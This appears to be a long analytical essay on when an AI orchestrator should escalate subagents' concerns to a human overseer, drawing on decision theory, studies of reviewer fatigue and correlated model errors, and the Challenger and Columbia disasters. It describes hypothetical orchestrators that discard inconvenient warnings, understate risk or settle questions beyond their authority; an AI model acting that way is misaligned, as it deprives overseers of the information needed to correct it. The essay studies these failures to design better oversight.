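Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and they describe the loop as a potential one. Much of their evidence for lost skills comes from other uses of AI and automation. Anthropic's experiment supports a narrower claim, that people lose attention within one session, and a break might restore it.

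They propose six groups of remedies. Developers can add friction at important moments, for example by having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Developers can also set in advance what the agent may do alone, and group related actions for review. Organisations that use agents can monitor the quality of people's reviews, train reviewers and have them practise without AI, schedule breaks and rotations, and assign reviews to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work.

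Batching and friction would both make an approval more like a plan, which people do seem to read. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that training is less promising, at least if it only tells people about the risks, because developers who knew of incidents approved more without close review than those who didn't.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also question whether better explanations would solve the problem, because reading them takes the same attention that is running out. The survey by Salerno and colleagues supports this second point: 42% of respondents sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

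Mitchell and colleagues disagree with Anthropic mainly over how much judgement to automate. They want automatic checks only for properties that need no judgement, while auto mode's classifier also judges whether the user has consented. The classifier makes most of its mistakes when judging consent, but a person on their fiftieth approval prompt may well make more.

An organisation could find out for itself by using one of their monitoring methods, which is to plant a known error in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic did essentially this to its 1,053 testers. A company could likewise slip an invented concern among those its orchestrator sends to the day-shift engineers, and arrange a break or a change of reviewer when they miss it. It would have to do this sparingly, because every planted concern is a false alarm.

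## When a concern is worth a person's attention

A company can plant errors to measure how well its engineers respond to the concerns they receive, but the orchestrator still has to decide which concerns to send them. The usual approach is to compare the loss a person would probably prevent with the time and attention it would take to ask them.

### Deriving the threshold

For a single concern, let p be the chance that it is real, L the loss if it is real and nobody deals with it, h the chance that the engineer prevents that loss if she hears about the concern, and c the loss from diverting her attention.

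If the orchestrator discards the concern, the expected loss is p × L. If it escalates the concern, she pays c for certain, and the loss still happens when the concern is real and she fails to avert it. Escalating is therefore the cheaper choice when

c + p × (1 − h) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × L × h > c

Dividing by L × h gives a threshold for p: the orchestrator should escalate when p is greater than c / (L × h).

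To use invented figures, suppose there is a 5% chance that the untested backup won't restore. A bad backup does harm only if the new copy is damaged too. If the chance of that is 2%, and losing the customer records would cost $10 million, then L is $200,000. The engineer can order a trial restore before five o'clock, so h is perhaps 90%. Waking her and running the restore would cost $200 in total. The left side is then $9,000, which is 45 times the cost. Waking her would be worthwhile even if the chance of a bad backup were only slightly more than one in 900.

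A concern can fail the test because just one of the three factors is close to zero. The refusal to copy the address table has a very low p, since the engineer approved the copying. The garbled accent in one surname is certainly a real error, but L is only a few dollars. The backup warning has the same p and L at half past five as it did earlier, but h is close to zero because the deletion has already happened.

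h should include only what the engineer adds. If a subagent can run the trial restore and the orchestrator has the authority to order it, the orchestrator should order the restore first and wake the engineer only if it fails or time is running out.

### Where the rule comes from

Chow derived an earlier version of this rule for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). His machine sorts items into classes, and it may decline to sort an item for a fixed penalty. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the machine does best to decline whenever the expected loss from guessing exceeds that penalty. With two classes, a loss of 1 for an error and a penalty of 0.2 for declining, the machine should decline unless one class has a probability above 80%. This rule is the same as p × L > c, with no h because Chow's penalty covers everything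 that happens after the machine declines.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a classifier doesn't need the exact probability. Once the probability is above 80%, it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96%. Similarly, the orchestrator can't tell whether the chance of a bad backup is 2% or 10%, but it only has to decide whether the chance is above one in 900, which it surely is for a backup that nobody has tested.

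*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same comparison to language models that can act on their own answer or pass the decision to a human. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. The researchers gave eight models predictions to make, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be. When the models weren't told how bad an error was compared with asking, they still had thresholds. GPT-5-mini switched from asking to acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91%. When the researchers stated the four-to-one ratio and let GPT-5-mini reason for longer, its share of correct decisions to act or ask rose from 65% to 87%. A company that wants its orchestrator to use a sensible threshold should therefore tell it how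 bad errors are compared with interruptions.

In that experiment the human is right by definition. Shaikh (2026) drops this assumption in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, which considers a junior AI agent that can hand its work to a senior one. If the senior is right 95% of the time and a handover does 1% as much harm as an error, the junior should hand over when its own chance of being right is below 94%. If the junior is already right more than 95% of the time, handing over makes results worse even if the handover itself does no harm, because the senior will introduce more errors than it corrects.

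The engineer is less likely to spoil good work, since she can read a warning and leave the plan alone. But she may still act on a false alarm, so c has to include the cost of that. Suppose she could respond to the backup warning only by postponing the migration, at a cost of $5,000, and did so nine times out of ten. The threshold would then rise from one in 900 to about one in 40. If she can check a concern cheaply, for example with a trial restore, it is worth sending at a much lower probability.

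### Four real problems among 200

The rule for a single concern doesn't show whether a filter helps over a whole night. Suppose that four of the 200 concerns in the migration are real, a base rate of 2%. A filter passes on 90% of the real concerns and 10% of the false ones:

- Real concerns escalated: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6
- False ones escalated: 0.1 × 196 = 19.6
- Total: about 23, of which 16% are real

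The predictive value has risen from 2% to 16%, but five in six of the messages she gets are still false alarms. The filter also discards an average of two real concerns every five nights.

This example assumes that the engineer acts on 14% of the real concerns in the list of 200 and 70% of those in the list of 23. The 70% is a guess. The 14% is what she would achieve if she read 28 of the 200 messages and judged each correctly. It is also close to the 13.6% of testers who blocked Anthropic's dangerous command, though that was a different task. Under these assumptions, she catches about 0.6 real problems without the filter (4 × 0.14) and about 2.5 with it (3.6 × 0.7).

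The filter catches more real problems if the share of real concerns it keeps, multiplied by her attention to the short list, exceeds her attention to the long one. If it keeps 90%, her attention has to rise by a ninth to break even:

| Acts on real concerns in long list | Acts on real concerns in short list | Caught without filter | Caught with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 70% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
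| 14% | 15.6% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 60% | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The last row is a real possibility. Yan's participants, for example, did not block more oversteps when a filter had removed the harmless prompts. If attention doesn't improve, an engineer using the filter saves time but catches fewer problems.

If attention really rises from 14% to 70%, as in the first row, a filter that discards three-quarters of the real concerns is still better than no filter. A company could therefore install a very bad filter, find that its engineers catch more problems than before, and conclude that the filter is good. To judge the filter, the company should compare it with a better one.

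Even with this filter, most failures happen after escalation. The engineer misses about 1.1 of the real concerns she receives, while the filter discards 0.4. Raising her response rate from 70% to 80%, perhaps by writing the concerns more clearly, would catch more problems than stopping the filter from discarding any real concerns.

### What one more message costs

The term c includes the attention that a concern takes away from the others. Suppose the engineer's chance of acting on any given real concern falls linearly from 70% at 23 messages to 14% at 200. Each added message then lowers that chance by about 0.3 percentage points. Since her list contains 3.6 real concerns, each added message reduces the expected number of problems she catches by about 0.011. To offset that loss, the message needs at least a 1.6% chance of raising a real concern, even if reading it takes no time.

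The concerns that the filter discards have, on average, about a 0.2% chance of being real, so the typical one isn't worth a person's attention. But a concern with ten times the usual loss is worth attention at a probability of only 0.16%, a tenth of the usual threshold. An orchestrator that uses the same probability cut-off for every concern will discard some high-loss concerns that a person should see.

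*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models this effect on later cases. An AI system either returns its own answer or sends the question to an expert with a queue. Sending it incurs the expert's fee plus a penalty for the expected delay to everything behind it. In the paper's experiments, the penalty for an error is 1 and the fee for a review is 0.25, so if the expert answered at once, the system should send any question it had more than a 25% chance of getting wrong. But the expert finishes a case in only 35% of rounds, and each round of waiting adds a penalty of 0.03 per case. By the paper's formula, the chance of error must then exceed 31% even when the queue is empty, and this threshold rises as the queue grows.

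Fatigue can make an expert less accurate, whereas a queue only delays their answers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy changes with every case. One simulated expert starts at 80% accuracy, warms up to 95%, and then declines towards 50%. The system learns to save the expert for hard cases, and to stop sending even those when the expert is worn out. It got more answers right than methods that assume constant accuracy, but the tests simulated the kind of fatigue it was built to handle.

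The engineer's limit could also be a fixed number. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) gives each expert a maximum number of cases per batch, such as a working day. If the engineer will read only ten messages tonight, the orchestrator should rank the concerns by p × L × h and send the top ten. Each concern sent then takes a place that could have gone to the best one left off, even if the engineer will have spare time tomorrow.

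Deciding which concerns to raise is harder because they arrive over time. At one in the morning, the orchestrator can't predict what subagents will report at four, so it has to save some of the person's attention for later concerns.

### An estimate from the party that is trying to finish

The orchestrator estimates p, and its developers trained it to complete tasks. Suppose a concern has a threshold of 2% and a true chance of 5%. If the orchestrator estimates the chance at 1%, it will discard the concern, and the arithmetic will appear to support the decision.

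DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in a model's confidence shifts its threshold by the same amount, and that the expected loss rises with the size of the bias. They compared models' implicit estimates of their own accuracy with their actual accuracy in 304 combinations of model and condition, and found overconfidence in 66% of them. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but the average hid errors in particular conditions that ranged from 38 points too pessimistic to 27 points too optimistic. Shaikh likewise shows that the extra loss from a handover policy depends on how well the agent's confidence matches its results, and concludes that improving this match helps more than using a more sophisticated rule.

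Besides having a separate model estimate p, the company can change the question it asks the orchestrator. If the question is "How likely is this?", the orchestrator can truthfully answer "unlikely" even when the probability is above a threshold of one in 900. If the company instead asks "What evidence puts this below one in 900?", the orchestrator has to produce a restore log or wake the engineer.

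The orchestrator also estimates L, h and c. Even if its estimate of p is honest, it can reach the same wrong decision by assuming that the engineer couldn't do anything about the problem.

### Losses that swamp everything else

Counting the problems an engineer catches can make a harmful filter look useful. Suppose three of the four real concerns would cost $5,000 each if missed, and the fourth, about the backup, would cost $200,000. With a filter that keeps the three small concerns and discards the one about the backup, the engineer catches 2.1 problems on average, more than three times the 0.6 caught with the unfiltered list. But the filtered list saves an average of $10,500, while the unfiltered list saves about $30,000.

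Weighting concerns by loss fixes that problem but creates another. Suppose a subagent warns that a changed setting might expose every customer's data, at a cost of $50 million. With h at 90% and c at $200, the threshold is one in 225,000. The engineer should therefore get a call if the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 but not if it is one in a million, and no model or person can tell which of those an odd-looking setting presents. And if a large enough L always gets a concern through, subagents that learn this will claim a large L for every concern. Much the same happened at Milford Haven, where the control system gave 87% of its alarms high priority.

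The orchestrator can ask the subagent for the chain of events that would lead to the loss, then check the link that is easiest to check, such as whether a setting is live or whether an exposed address can be reached from outside. If that link doesn't hold, the estimated risk can fall by a factor of a thousand. The orchestrator can also combine several unlikely dangers into one message, so that the engineer is interrupted only once. Some kinds of concern are better handled by a fixed rule that overrides the calculation.

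Expected value may be the wrong measure here. It treats a one in 1,000 chance of losing $10 million as equal to a certain loss of $10,000, but a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 million has good reason to prefer the certain loss. The accountable human should decide how much risk to accept.

### Weak concerns that add up

A rule that judges concerns one at a time can discard every piece of a serious warning. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the new database is damaged, and the orchestrator escalates a concern only if it raises that chance to at least 5%. Five subagents each report a different problem: a row count that is slightly off, a checksum that doesn't match, a copying job that restarted, some dates in the future, and an index that takes too long to load. Each problem is three times as likely if the database is damaged as if it is sound. Any one report raises the chance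 of damage to only about 3%, so the orchestrator discards all five, although together they raise it to about 71%. This assumes that, whether or not the database is damaged, one problem doesn't make another more likely.

Any one report raises the odds that the database is damaged from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%, so the orchestrator discards it. But each independent report multiplies the odds by 3, so five reports raise them to 243:99, a probability of 71%. Shaikh does the equivalent in logarithms, adding instead of multiplying, when he updates an agent's confidence from a series of signals.

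Only the orchestrator receives all five reports, so nobody else can put them together. It should keep a record of the concerns it doesn't pass on, group them by the problem they might point to, and re-estimate the probability of that problem when a new concern arrives. The engineer then needs one message that the database may be damaged, with the five observations listed.

The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent given the true state of the database. If a brief network failure caused all five oddities, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

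### Copies that agree

Independence is least likely when several copies of one model examine the same thing. Statisticians have a formula for this. If n judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to judge the same answers ten times each. The correlations between a model's repeated judgments ran from 0.50 to 0.93 on the main set of questions, so ten judgments carried the information of between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

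Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product labels and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 were worth about 2.6 independent judges. Judges from the same family were largely redundant, so adding a new family helped much more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to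 make the same mistakes.

In the earlier example, the database had a 1% chance of being damaged. If five copies of one model read the same log and all call it suspicious, with a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.7 independent readers. Their agreement raises the probability of damage to roughly 6%, whereas five independent signs would raise it to 71%.

The same discount applies when copies agree that nothing is wrong, and this case is more dangerous for an orchestrator that wants to settle an objection. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were chosen to be difficult, so the 48% won't carry over to ordinary work. But the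 result shows that a model can consistently repeat an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

A lone dissenter may well be right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option. If one subagent objects to a deletion and four copies see no problem, the orchestrator should find out what the objector has seen that the others haven't, rather than count votes. Subagents that share a model can still have independent evidence if they opened different files.

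### Sampling the discards

An orchestrator with a badly chosen threshold will keep discarding real concerns until somebody checks what it discards. Reading every discarded concern would defeat the purpose of the filter, so a reviewer has to read a sample.

If a share e of the discards is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen discards are all correct is (1 − e)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets this equal to 5% and solves for e, which gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with a sample with no errors. For samples larger than about 30, e is very close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from a new technique. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can claim only that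 the death rate is probably below 3%.

Suppose someone checks 30 random discards after each night's migration work. The filter discards about 177 concerns a night, of which 0.4 are real, so the sample includes a wrongly discarded concern about once in 15 nights and is clean on the others. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 30 means that the error rate is probably below 10%, which would allow 17 wrong discards in a night that had only four real concerns. Twenty clean nights in a row would lower the limit to 0.5%, still twice the true rate. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, a study of possible markers for liver cancer, has the same problem, because a small sample will usually miss something rare even when it is present.

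The sample should therefore favour severe concerns. Suppose 17 of the 177 discards would be serious if real, and that these include half of the wrongly discarded concerns. With the same amount of reading, a reviewer who checks all 17 and 13 of the other 160 will find a wrong discard about once in five nights, and will miss none of the serious ones. To estimate the overall error rate, the reviewer has to count each mistake among the 13 about twelve times, because each of the 13 stands for about twelve discards.

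The 13 should still be chosen at random, because the orchestrator may have labelled a serious concern as minor. The orchestrator also shouldn't know in advance which discards the reviewer will pick. American laboratories that screen cervical smears do something similar. They re-examine at least 10% of the slides they have judged negative, include some from patients at higher risk, and keep the screeners from knowing which slides will be re-examined.

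Reading thirty discards takes about fifteen minutes, longer than reading the 23 escalated concerns. Someone on the day shift should read them, but for some, reading won't be enough. For example, the only way to find out whether the backup warning was real is to restore the backup. A review the next day is also too late for a database deleted at five, so the reviewer, or at least an independent model, should check the severe discards before any irreversible step.

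The orchestrator can then use the results to correct its estimates. If it has been discarding concerns that it gave a 1% chance of being real, and 4% of those in the sample prove real, its estimates are too low by a factor of four. It should raise them before it applies the threshold again.

### When only escalated concerns are checked

Most companies will check only the concerns that reached a person. Doctors call the resulting error verification bias, which arises when a test's result determines which patients get the definitive examination.

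Cronin and Vickers (2008) work through an invented example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients scanned, 100 have abnormal scans, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if cancer is as common in the rest of each group as in those who had a biopsy, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer. The scan then caught only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

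The correction is fragile because it depends on so few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the estimate would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none, 100%. An audit of an orchestrator's discards will usually find at most two mistakes, so the company should treat any figure for the share of real concerns its filter keeps as very uncertain.

Without an audit, someone who examines only the 23 escalated concerns will find no misses, no matter how many real concerns the filter discarded. They will see that only three or four of the 23 were real and that every error they can find is a false alarm, so they may tighten the filter.

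An orchestrator that learns from experience can cut itself off from the feedback it needs. In the system that Saketos and colleagues study, the only feedback is an expert's verdict on the questions that the system defers. If a few lucky results lead the system to overestimate its accuracy on one kind of question, it stops deferring that kind and receives no more verdicts that could correct the estimate. This happened in their experiments to a version that relied on plain averages. Their own algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy that is plausible given the evidence, so it keeps deferring unfamiliar kinds of question until it has enough verdicts to justify stopping.

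An orchestrator can do the same with a subagent's concerns. Suppose the engineer has checked two warnings about untested backups and found both backups fine. Two false alarms are compatible with almost any rate of real problems, even though the plain average gives a rate of zero. By the rule of three, a record of n false alarms and no real ones justifies discarding the next concern only if 3/n is below the threshold. That takes more than 150 false alarms for a concern with a threshold of 2%, and more than 2,700 for the backup warning, whose threshold is one in 900.

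## What turns filtering into suppression

An orchestrator can use a threshold to decide when a concern is worth the engineer's attention, but having a threshold doesn't show that the orchestrator was entitled to decide, or that it looked at the concern at all. If it puts the chance of a bad backup at one in 2,000 and doesn't wake the engineer, it is taking a small risk with the company's customer records, and it needs someone's prior agreement to do that.

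Suppression could plausibly be defined by motive, effect or authority. Under the first definition, an orchestrator suppresses a concern if it drops it for being inconvenient. Under the second, suppression is the loss of a valid concern. Under the third, an orchestrator suppresses a concern by deciding a question it had no authority to decide. The record of the Challenger launch offers some support for each definition.

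### The objection before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the two rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's two booster rockets.

NASA's launch decisions went through four levels. Contractors at Level IV certified their hardware to project managers at Level III. Those managers reported to the program manager at Level II, Arnold Aldrich, who reported to Jesse Moore at Level I.

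On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier shuttle flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight, a year before, hot gas had got past the first ring and left black grease behind it. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to seal, so on a conference call that evening Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F.

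The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed what followed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA at Level III, disputed the reasoning behind Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. A colleague said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Then a senior vice president told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching.

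Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz. He gave three reasons to cancel: the O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and high seas that were driving back the booster recovery ships. The two men told him they would pass his concerns on. Towards midnight they spoke to Aldrich by phone about the ships and, briefly, the ice, but did not mention the O-rings.

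Aldrich, Moore and the launch director testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Reinartz confirmed that he had decided not to take it to Level II, and Mulloy called it "clearly a Level III issue that had been resolved".

The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have approved the launch if they had known all the facts. The launch director agreed, although by then he knew how the flight had ended. Merely mentioning the engineers' objections might not have been enough to stop the launch. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters but was outside the launch decision chain, heard before the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed it and that the matter was resolved. He saw the signed recommendation and raised no objection. He later said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers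 opposed the launch.

### Motive, effect and authority

Aldrich was equally uninformed whether Mulloy and Reinartz acted in good or bad faith. Someone who judges by motive will notice the pressure to launch. Mulloy had asked something like whether Thiokol expected NASA to wait until April, though he said people quoted this out of context. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. But *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a study by the sociologist Vaughan, argues that what happened at NASA was a disastrous mistake and not misconduct. If Vaughan is right, judging by motive clears Mulloy and Reinartz, even though they left Aldrich uninformed.

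Under the motive account, harmless discards also count as suppression. Suppose the orchestrator in the migration doesn't want to hear that 4,000 orders are missing, and it drops the warning after a recount finds them all. Dropping the warning is convenient for the orchestrator, but the recount has answered the concern. An orchestrator trained to finish tasks may also drop awkward concerns without having a real motive.

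Judging by effect avoids guessing at motives, but it treats an honest mistake as suppression. Suppose the orchestrator orders a trial restore of the backup, the restore succeeds, and the disk holding the backup fails an hour later, just after the deletion. The orchestrator missed a valid concern, but it did what the engineer would have done in its place. Calling this suppression would leave no separate term for an orchestrator that never checked the backup.

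By the same account, an orchestrator is not at fault if it drops the backup warning unread because its summary is getting long and the backup happens to be sound, since nothing was lost. But it will presumably do the same with a later warning about another backup.

The Commission found fault with a decision even though it caused no harm. Rockwell, which built the shuttle itself, told Aldrich on the morning of the launch that it could not assure him the ice on the pad was safe. NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the shuttle, and Aldrich went ahead. The ice played no part in the accident, but the Commission called the decision questionable because nobody knew what engine ignition would do to the ice. This was not suppression, because the concern reached Aldrich, who was entitled to decide, and Rockwell had put it so vaguely that he could hardly tell it was an objection.

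The authority account explains Challenger best. Mulloy argued that he needed no waiver because no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint, and that Level III solved many problems without telling Aldrich. Aldrich replied that the program required critical problems to be reported to him and then to Level I. Since 1982 NASA had listed the O-rings among the parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a seal was damaged in 1985, it had also placed a formal constraint on further launches, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers. Level III had no authority to settle a problem that could destroy the shuttle, whether or not a launch rule covered temperature.

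Authority alone isn't enough, however, because someone who has the authority to settle a concern can settle it without looking.

### The pictures of Columbia's wing

Foam from the fuel tank struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January 2003. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had caught the damage clearly. Within six days they had made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and two NASA managers had asked the military what it could do. On the seventh day Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, cancelled the effort, and the military received the cancellation within 90 minutes of the request.

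Ham had asked several senior colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures, and they all said no. She didn't ask the engineers who were analysing the strike. When they heard about the refusal, they understood they would have to show a "mandatory" need. They couldn't, because they needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was.

According to notes from the time, Ham also reasoned that nobody could do anything about damage even if a picture showed it. In the threshold, this amounts to setting h, the chance that the person who hears of a problem can prevent the loss, to zero. A later NASA study found that a second shuttle might have reached the crew before they ran out of clean air if managers had established the damage before the seventh day, and called the rescue challenging but feasible. The first request for a picture came on the second day, early enough to leave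 time for a rescue. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and its crew of seven died.

Ham's team had also heard only a shortened account of the engineers' doubts. The engineers' own briefing on the damage took 40 minutes, and the version that reached Ham's team took about three. The short version left out that the engineers' damage model was based on tests with pieces of debris about 400 times smaller than the foam. The official minutes of the meeting did not mention the foam.

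Deciding whether to ask for pictures was probably within Ham's authority, so the authority account gives little reason to fault her. Her mistake was asking who wanted the pictures without asking why.

### What the engineer handed over

A better account can start from what a person gives an orchestrator when they delegate a task, and it needs three premises.

A person's attention is limited. The engineer can't judge 200 concerns well in one night, so something has to choose among them.

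The orchestrator also has delegated authority over the task. *InconLens* describes an orchestrator that monitors its workers and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. The orchestrator needs that authority to run the migration while the engineer sleeps.

The third premise is that this authority lets the orchestrator answer concerns but not accept risks that belong to others. The orchestrator answers a concern by finding the missing fact, changing the plan, or pointing to a decision the engineer has already made. It accepts a risk when it goes ahead without resolving the objection. The engineer delegated the job of moving the database, but not the decision about whether the company may lose its customer records, which her employer may never have authorized her to make.

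It follows that the orchestrator may discard a concern it has answered, but must pass on one that leaves somebody else's risk in place.

Every task involves some risk. When the engineer delegates a task, she also lets the orchestrator accept the ordinary risks that anyone would expect to come with it, such as a garbled accent in a surname. The third premise is therefore less strict than it looks, because the orchestrator doesn't have to wake her about every risk. She or her company can set the limit more exactly, for example by allowing the orchestrator to accept any reversible loss with an expected cost below $200.

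The threshold needs such a line too. When the orchestrator discards a concern because p × L × h is too small, it accepts a small remaining risk on the engineer's behalf, since it hasn't shown that the concern is wrong. It may accept only as much risk as she or the company has allowed.

### Conditions for a legitimate discard

A discard is legitimate if all of these hold:

- The orchestrator judged the concern on its merits.
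- It had the authority to settle the concern.
- It did so before any irreversible step that the concern bears on.
- It recorded the discard and the reason.
- It followed a rule that the accountable human would endorse on seeing it.

The orchestrator has suppressed a concern if it fails any of the conditions on merits, authority or timing. If it meets all three but doesn't record the discard, or follows a rule nobody would endorse, the discard may still have been right, but the engineer can't tell.

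Because the orchestrator made the plan, it may sincerely judge every objection weak on its merits. One way to catch this is to check whether the subagent had to prove the plan unsafe or the orchestrator had to prove it safe. Boisjoly testified that NASA's launch reviews normally required proof that it was safe to fly, but on the evening before the Challenger launch the engineers had to prove that it wasn't. Thiokol's head of engineering said he only realised this days later. Columbia's engineers faced the same reversal. An orchestrator reverses the burden of proof in the same way if it drops the backup warning because the subagent hasn't proved the backup bad. It has answered the concern only if it can name evidence against it, such as the log of a successful restore.

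Judging 200 concerns one by one may also take too long. But the orchestrator can use a tested rule to judge a whole class of concerns together if it confirms that the rule's condition holds. Control rooms handle alarms on a switched-off pump this way.

**Within its authority.** Nobody writes down every limit of a delegated task, and Mulloy could argue that the decision about the joint was his. But doubt about who has authority over a large risk is a reason to ask, and asking often takes little effort. Mulloy was already talking to Aldrich about the recovery ships and could have mentioned the joint in one more sentence, though that might have stopped the launch. For small risks, the orchestrator can assume it has the authority, since asking every time would overwhelm whoever it reports to.

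Under this condition, an orchestrator can still overrule a subagent, provided that whoever makes the final decision is entitled to make it. Boisjoly, who lost the argument, similarly told the Commission that managers had every right to hear an engineer and then decide against him.

**Before the irreversible step.** An open concern holds up only the step it is about, so the migration can continue even though some concern is always open. The backup warning bears on the deletion at five o'clock, and nineteen subagents can go on copying tables in the meantime. But the orchestrator has to resolve the warning before the deletion runs. If it is still "looking into" the backup at that point, it has discarded the warning without deciding to. In one run described in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), two subagents gave safer advice, but the orchestrator left a third, riskier one in charge and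 began checking only after it had acted.

Recording a concern does no good if nobody reads the log, and the log can later be used as an excuse. Mulloy told the Commission that everyone had known about the O-rings because the problem was in the flight readiness record all the way up. The Commission found that the readiness reviews for Challenger's last flight did not mention it. NASA's system for tracking faults should have caught the damage too, but the booster project had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody had to log it.

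Recording an objection doesn't count as telling the engineer. A reviewer can sample the record, and the orchestrator can go back to it when a related concern comes in, so it needs to include the objection in the subagent's own words and a reason that someone could check. The blog post *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't* describes a guard program that stopped a set of instructions because they called a file "out of scope". The writer had a good reason to exclude the file, but people and agents also use that phrase to excuse work they would rather not do. "Level III issue" has the same defect. The writer replaced "out of scope" with the facts: the file was a separate, finished piece of work, and the agent should not edit, merge or delete it.

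**The filtering must follow a rule the engineer would endorse.** An orchestrator can too easily conclude that she would have agreed to drop a particular concern, so the condition applies to the rule rather than the single case, and the orchestrator should sometimes show her the rule. She will probably accept "I drop questions about phone formats once I have chosen one", but she will reject "I drop warnings about backups if the plan names a backup" as soon as she reads it, even though it may have seemed like common sense at the time.

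People also endorse bad rules, often because they are tired of prompts, and her endorsement can't give the orchestrator more authority than she has. The condition is still useful because it exposes rules that work only while she doesn't know about them.

### What hindsight does to a warning

Vaughan's research raises an objection to this way of judging. After an accident, one warning stands out, and it is easy to forget how many similar warnings people had examined and accepted. The Challenger engineers saw mixed signals, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none. Some signals seemed to come from freak circumstances that wouldn't recur, and others became so frequent that they looked like normal operation. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how repeated fixes to the O-rings seemed to work, because the shuttle kept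 coming back.

The evidence that night was also mixed. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F too. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight had been much worse, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. An orchestrator with 200 concerns has to judge similarly mixed evidence. The backup warning stands out in this example partly because the example was built around it.

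Vaughan is right that "they should have seen it coming" is a poor standard. The conditions depend instead on what the orchestrator knew and did at the time, so an orchestrator that examines a warning, finds a good answer and turns out to be wrong has met them. No one needed hindsight to notice that the company that built the boosters had advised in writing against the launch. Managers at Level III could have told Aldrich about that advice, and about McDonald's continuing doubts, without believing that the O-rings would fail.

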